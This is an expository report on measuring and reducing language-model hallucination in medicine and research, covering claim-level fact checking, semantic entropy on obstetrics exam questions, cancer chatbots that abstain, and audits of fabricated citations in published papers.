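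In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of splitting answers into claims, using 300 answers to patients' questions. A language model had rewritten these answers from doctors' replies. The researchers also checked the claims from three of the answers by hand.

| Method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
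| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 |

FActScore, designed for biographies, produced many claims that could not be verified, lacked a condition or referred to an unnamed "they". VeriScore's claims were mostly valid, but it extracted so few that errors elsewhere in an answer would go unchecked. MedScore, which gives the splitting model the surrounding text and examples of medical answers, found the most valid claims. The comparison used only three answers, too few for precise rates, and Huang and colleagues developed MedScore on the collection those answers came from.

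The instructions for splitting an answer into claims should specify what to preserve. A prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells the model to state one thing per claim, keep expressions of uncertainty in the original words and replace pronouns such as "she". It also requires "No evidence of pneumonia" to remain a negative finding.

A weak entailment model can misjudge even a correctly split claim. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa, which sometimes failed to recognize that two answers meant the same thing. They therefore relaxed the two-way rule so that two answers matched if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. For most questions, this correctly groups "1998" with "1 October 1998". But it also matches "KRAS" with both "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". If "KRAS" is the first answer in a cluster, both mutations can join it, and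 the score then doesn't reflect the conflict between them.

Judges that compare claims with sources can miss single-word changes. *MedFabric* (2026) tests detectors on medical statements altered by one word. The detectors most easily caught changes to a number or a direction, such as "higher" to "lower". They had more trouble when one plausible molecule replaced another, and the most trouble when "with" became "without". A retrieved passage about a different group of patients may not contradict any of these changes.

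False alarms also add up over a long answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, an answer with 20 correct claims has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. Farrow and colleagues found that fact checks based on retrieval caught some errors that rubrics missed but also flagged the original answers. When language models do the splitting, questioning and judging, each step can introduce errors. *IUQ* (2026), which presents another method for scoring claims, acknowledges that the program is not guaranteed to detect these errors.

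### Checking claims against a simulator

Some scientific claims have no passage to check them against. A question might ask how an influenza season would develop in four US states if each case infected 2.2 others on average and 10% of people were already immune. No paper is likely to cover that exact combination, but a simulator can calculate the outcome. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulators this way for questions about climate, influenza and urban traffic.

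Their system, SimulRAG, first answers without the simulator, then decides which claims to check:

1. It draws five answers, splits them into claims and merges duplicates.
2. It links each claim to the answers that support it. A claim's confidence depends on how central it is in this network, so a claim that all five answers support scores higher than one found in a single answer.
3. GPT-4o reads the simulator's handbook and judges whether the simulator could verify the claim.
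4. If the confidence is below 0.4 and the simulator can verify the claim, the model compares the claim with the simulator's output and corrects it if necessary.
5. The system discards any remaining claims with confidence below 0.4 and writes the final answer from the rest.

The researchers tested SimulRAG on 2,200 questions with GPT-4o and Claude models. On average, its answers contained 30.4% more distinct true claims than those of the best competing retrieval method, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher.

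They also compared ways of choosing which claims to check when the system could check only some of them. The table gives the average F1, which here balances keeping true claims against excluding false ones. I calculated the averages from the published scores for three subjects, with two models for each. The average was about 0.67 without checking, and checking every claim raised it to about 0.84.

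| Share of claims checked | Chosen at random | Most uncertain | Most uncertain that the simulator can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 45% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Checking 45% of the claims achieved most of the possible gain. Choosing the most uncertain claims to check raised F1 by only 1 to 3 points over choosing at random, and excluding claims that the simulator could not verify added another 2 to 5. On the traffic questions with GPT-4o, choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random.

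The model can also misuse a correct number from the simulator. The researchers traced about 165 explicit errors among some 21,000 claims. In about 70% of these errors, the model had the relevant output but misread its size or context when it rewrote the claim.

The results measure agreement with the simulators more than factual accuracy, because the same simulators produced the reference answers. The prompt also tells the model to treat the simulators' output as completely correct. If a climate simulator underestimates warming in a region, SimulRAG could replace a true claim with a false one and give it full confidence. Like systems that search only when samples disagree, SimulRAG can also miss an error that appears in all five initial answers.

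## Deciding which answers to trust in medicine and research

A wrong answer about a drug can harm a patient, and an invented reference in a published paper can mislead readers and the retrieval systems that later search the paper. Tests on medical questions show how far uncertainty scores and retrieval reduce the risk to patients. Two large audits have counted the invented references that reached the scientific literature despite review.

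### Semantic entropy on obstetrics questions

In a 2025 University of Oxford study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested the method on about 1,650 questions from membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers reworded the multiple-choice questions to require short answers, and GPT-4o answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1. A language model then grouped the answers by meaning and marked them against reference answers.

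GPT-4o got about half the questions right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 and its discrete version 0.75, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The scores were slightly lower on the second part of the examination, which tests clinical reasoning more than knowledge. At a temperature of 0.2, the AUROC fell to 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.67 for the discrete version.

The paper describes these scores as calibration, but it reports no calibration error. The closest evidence comes from three specialists who reviewed 105 randomly chosen questions. The table shows how often they judged an answer right, grouped by how many clusters the ten answers formed.

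| Clusters | Most common meaning right | Lowest-perplexity answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |

Judging by the percentages, the answers formed a single cluster for 21 of the 105 questions, and the specialists accepted the shared meaning for 19. A system that answered only when all ten samples agreed would answer a fifth of the questions and get about a tenth of its answers wrong. With so few questions, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 30%. If an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, so agreement alone would not justify giving even these answers.

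With the specialists' marks, semantic entropy's AUROC rose to 0.97, while perplexity's was 0.57. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the study marked the most common meaning for semantic entropy but a single answer for perplexity. In 21 cases, all ten answers formed one cluster, which therefore included the lowest-perplexity answer. The specialists accepted the shared meaning in 19 of these cases but the individual answer in only 12 (57%). Either some clusters mixed different answers, or the specialists applied a stricter standard to single answers. Since a patient or doctor would see one answer, the 57% acceptance rate may be more relevant.

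Some clusters probably contained answers with different meanings. The specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of questions, meaning that every cluster had a single meaning that no other cluster shared. The score can still rank questions when the grouping is this poor, because highly varied answers tend to fall into many clusters even if some divisions are wrong. But the number of clusters is then an unreliable count of the model's different answers, so a hospital should not set a threshold on it without checking the clusters first.

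### Harm that agreement does not reveal

Newer clinical tests measure kinds of error that short-answer exam questions can't show. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health and counted a response as harmful if it recommended something unsafe or omitted something needed for safety. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 47.5%. Most models recognised urgent cases, but their awareness of contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) ranged from 18% to 94%. If ten answers agree on the right drug but all omit the same contraindication, their semantic entropy is zero, so it would not flag the omission.

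Answers can also be wrong because the question leaves out important information. *MATRI* (2026) presents an assistant for maternal health. Experts rated 59 of its informational answers and found serious errors of correctness in two, both in response to questions that lacked important information. In one case, the system reassured the user about a stage of pregnancy that the user had not stated.

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) tested whether a model is less certain when it has less information about a patient. Across 150 cases, it compared the completeness of each symptom history with the semantic entropy of five sampled diagnoses. More complete histories had lower entropy, but the correlation was only −0.18, so completeness accounted for about 3% of the variation. A separate checklist of required details is a better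 way than semantic entropy to decide whether a system has asked enough questions.

Direct evidence on medical hallucination is still scarce. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

### Cancer chatbots that decline to answer

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured how many more questions chatbots leave unanswered when they rely on a trustworthy source. They built six chatbots by combining two models with three sources of information: the website of Japan's national Cancer Information Service (CIS), Google search results, or nothing beyond the model's training. They asked each chatbot the same 62 questions in Japanese, once each. The CIS website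 covered half of the questions. The other half were on topics it did not cover, taken from a public question-and-answer site.

A clinician reviewed the answers and consulted a second, more experienced clinician on unclear cases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names or incorrect facts, or presented a claim without evidence as certain. For example, several chatbots named one mushroom as the most effective against cancer. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

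| Source and model | Unanswered | Answered | Hallucinations | Share of answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 40 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 32 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| None, GPT-4 | 0 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The safest chatbot left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. It was right to decline 31 of them, because its source did not cover them. The website did answer the other nine, which points to a failure in the search or in the model's use of the passages. GPT-3.5 answered all but one of the covered questions from the same source, though two of its answers contained hallucinations. GPT-4 avoided two errors by leaving eight more questions unanswered, so its extra caution was worthwhile only if an error is more than four times as bad as an abstention. Its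 22 answers contained no errors, but that result is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

Web search helped only where good information existed. On questions that CIS covered, 12% of the answers based on Google contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of the answers without retrieval. On questions that CIS did not cover, the rate was 45% with Google and 34% without retrieval. Web search still reduced the number of hallucinations on these questions, but only because the chatbots answered less often. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that some of the pages were wrong or lacked evidence, but they did not check them. Both models are old, and the study was small.

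### Telling an invented reference from a typing error

A reference may not match any database record because a model invented it, or because an author misspelled or shortened the title or cited a document the database does not include. Two audits published in May 2026 handled this problem differently.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Their program looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues, allowing for small differences in spelling, and found 95.1% of them. It then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for the titles that still had no match.

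The researchers estimated how many of the remaining references were invented without classifying each one. They used the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as an estimate of ordinary errors, and attributed the later excess to invention. Suppose 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none now. In a million references today, 13,000 would be unmatched, and about 3,000 of those would count as invented, although nobody could say which. This method works as long as the rate of ordinary errors stays the same.

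By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data ended in August and the researchers assumed that the trend continued. About 64% of the August estimate came from PubMed Central, where the researchers had examined only a tenth of recent papers. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports the idea that language models caused the rise. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

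Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, did classify individual references. The researchers checked 97.1 million references from PubMed Central papers that carried a PubMed identifier. The classification had four steps:

1. Retrieve the record for the identifier and compare its title with the title in the reference.
2. If they differ, discard the mismatch if it came from faulty text extraction.
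3. Use a language model to recognise informal versions of real titles. One reference, for example, had abbreviated "people with intellectual disabilities" to "ID" and shortened the rest of the title.
4. Search for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If any of them has the paper, the reference merely has the wrong identifier. If none does, count it as fabricated.

This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the program's results. Based on their judgements, its precision was 91%, meaning that about one in eleven references it flagged as fabricated was not. The study did not measure how many fabrications the program missed.

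The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references. It found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues found a rate for August 2025 equivalent to about 1,400 per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central, about 27 times as many. The audit included only references with a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference has one only if it carries the identifier of another paper. The two results are therefore compatible, and both show a steep rise.

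Neither audit proves how any single reference was invented, and Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source. Invented references affect retrieval in the same way whatever their source. A search for a broad medical question is likely to return review articles, where the rate of fake references was 57% higher than in other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

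### Why lookup is better than entropy for references

How much a model's answers vary has little to do with whether the papers it cites exist. If a model recommends ten different real papers on sotorasib in ten samples, semantic entropy is at its maximum, but it is zero if the model gives the same invented title every time. *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, found that famous titles recur from run to run, while models more often fabricate less prominent works. Repetition is therefore some evidence that a paper is real, but it helps least with the obscure papers that a specialist needs.

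Asking a model to judge a reference can't replace a search either. In the same test, models identified valid and invalid citations with an average accuracy of 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Comparisons between models used as checkers can also be unstable. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, two models differed by 0.3 percentage points in each of two sessions, but a different model led each time.

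A database lookup takes one query and gives the same result each time. Its main weakness at scale is false alarms. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called these the hardest technical problem of the audit. A program that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would raise about 9,700 false alarms across 97.1 million references, more than twice the number of fabrications the audit found. The same error rate would hardly matter for a single answer with 20 references, and a person can check the few references that remain unmatched.

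Lookup can also appear to confirm a paper that does not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their own program accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so it would have accepted an invented title that met this test. To confirm that a paper exists, a system should require the publisher's record or the text of the paper, not just citations in other papers.

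### The newest models rarely invent references

Newer language models may confabulate less. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published by Stanford University on 2 November, repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, invented 55% of the citations in the short literature reviews it wrote. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

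Queen and Zou classify the old finding as expired, meaning that the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a finding could be classified as expired even at a rate that no journal could accept. The direct result for the two named models is stronger evidence. The study also classifies hallucination in niche domains as weakened but not expired, and specialised science is closer to that case than to a short review on a general topic.

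These results are consistent with the audits. The biomedical papers in the *Lancet* study appeared by February 2026, typically 100 to 200 days after submission, so their authors used earlier models. Many people will also keep using older or cheaper models. A model that never invents a reference can still copy an invented one from a published paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that invented citations persisted even when models could search the web. As models invent fewer papers, more of the remaining errors will be real papers cited with the wrong identifier or for claims they do not support, and looking up a title catches only the wrong identifiers.

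### How well people catch what a system misses

Many designs rely on a person to catch the remaining errors, but reviewers miss a large share of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Moderators and peer reviewers do not normally check reference lists, so these figures don't measure how well people catch invented references when that is their task. Deliberate checks can also fail. After using a chatbot to polish a commentary, Topaz checked all the citations, but an invented one remained until a journal editor questioned it.

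Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

Doctors do not automatically benefit from a good model's advice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone was about 90% accurate. The trial tested doctors using a model as an assistant, so having experts review only the answers that a detector has flagged needs its own trial.

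The few studies of warnings are modestly encouraging. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found five studies of how systems communicate with users. In one, by Pak and colleagues, people detected false answers somewhat better when a chatbot used polite or hedged language than when its tone was neutral. This is more useful than general distrust, which would lead people to reject true answers as well. In another, by Hwang and colleagues, people were less likely to accept medical misinformation when told explicitly that the system might hallucinate. The effect was strongest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so warnings may be least effective for the users who most need them.

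Both studies changed the wording or tone of the system's messages, so they do not show how users would respond to a warning that appears only on uncertain answers. Users may also take the absence of such a warning as a guarantee that the answer is correct, even though consistent errors would carry no warning.

### Choosing what to do with one answer

A system with a single answer can give it, search further, abstain or pass it to an expert. If the question leaves out something that would change the answer, the system should first ask the user about it.

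| Choice | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | the risk of error is below the limit set by its cost | the measured error rate of similar answers with similar scores, and a current source that supports the claim for this kind of patient or experiment |
| Search further | the samples disagree, or the passages lack the answer | a reason to expect an answer elsewhere, such as an untried synonym or a suitable database |
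| Abstain | a reasonable search finds no adequate source | a record of what the system searched, and a safe next step for the user |
| Send it to an expert | the sources conflict, or the answer depends on judgement about a particular case | a qualified person with enough time, who sees the question, the sources and the reason for the referral |

An uncertainty score is only part of the evidence needed to decide whether to give an answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines the score with a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is correct. A developer without access to that state can combine the score with the source check instead. The obstetrics results suggest that even unanimous answers need this check.

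In the cancer study, GPT-4 should have searched again with different terms for the nine questions whose answers were on the CIS website. Searching the website again would not have helped with the 31 questions it did not cover, so GPT-4 should have abstained on those unless it could search another reliable source. A system that receives a question about drug interactions should query an established interaction database before it searches the literature. In a study that Artsi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 identified 80 clinically relevant drug interactions in real patients' medication lists, while a standard method based on such databases identified 280. GPT-4's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the question.

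Abstaining has its own risks in medicine. Someone who describes heavy bleeding in pregnancy needs to be told to seek urgent care, even if the system can't say what is causing it. In a less urgent case, GPT-3.5 with retrieval from the CIS website had no information on hospitals for bile duct cancer in one part of Sapporo, so it referred the user to a cancer support centre. The same model without retrieval listed hospitals, one of which did not exist.

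Expert review is limited mainly by time. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of cancer chatbots, notes proposals to have an expert approve every answer before the patient sees it. If the obstetrics system gave only unanimous answers, 84 of every 105 questions would go to a specialist, who could just as well answer them directly. Better retrieval and a better model can reduce that number. Raising the uncertainty threshold also reduces it, but patients then receive answers that were previously withheld as too uncertain.

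Suppose a user asks whether drug X is safe in pregnancy, and all ten sampled answers are yes. The system finds a trial that supports this, but only for the last three months of pregnancy, so it asks how far along the user is. The user is eight weeks pregnant. A second search finds one small study of early pregnancy that reports no harm and another that reports a possible risk. The system should now send the question and both studies to a pharmacist or obstetrician, and tell the user not to rely on the first answer. Although all ten answers agreed, the referral is needed because the original question left out the stage of pregnancy and the studies of early pregnancy conflict.
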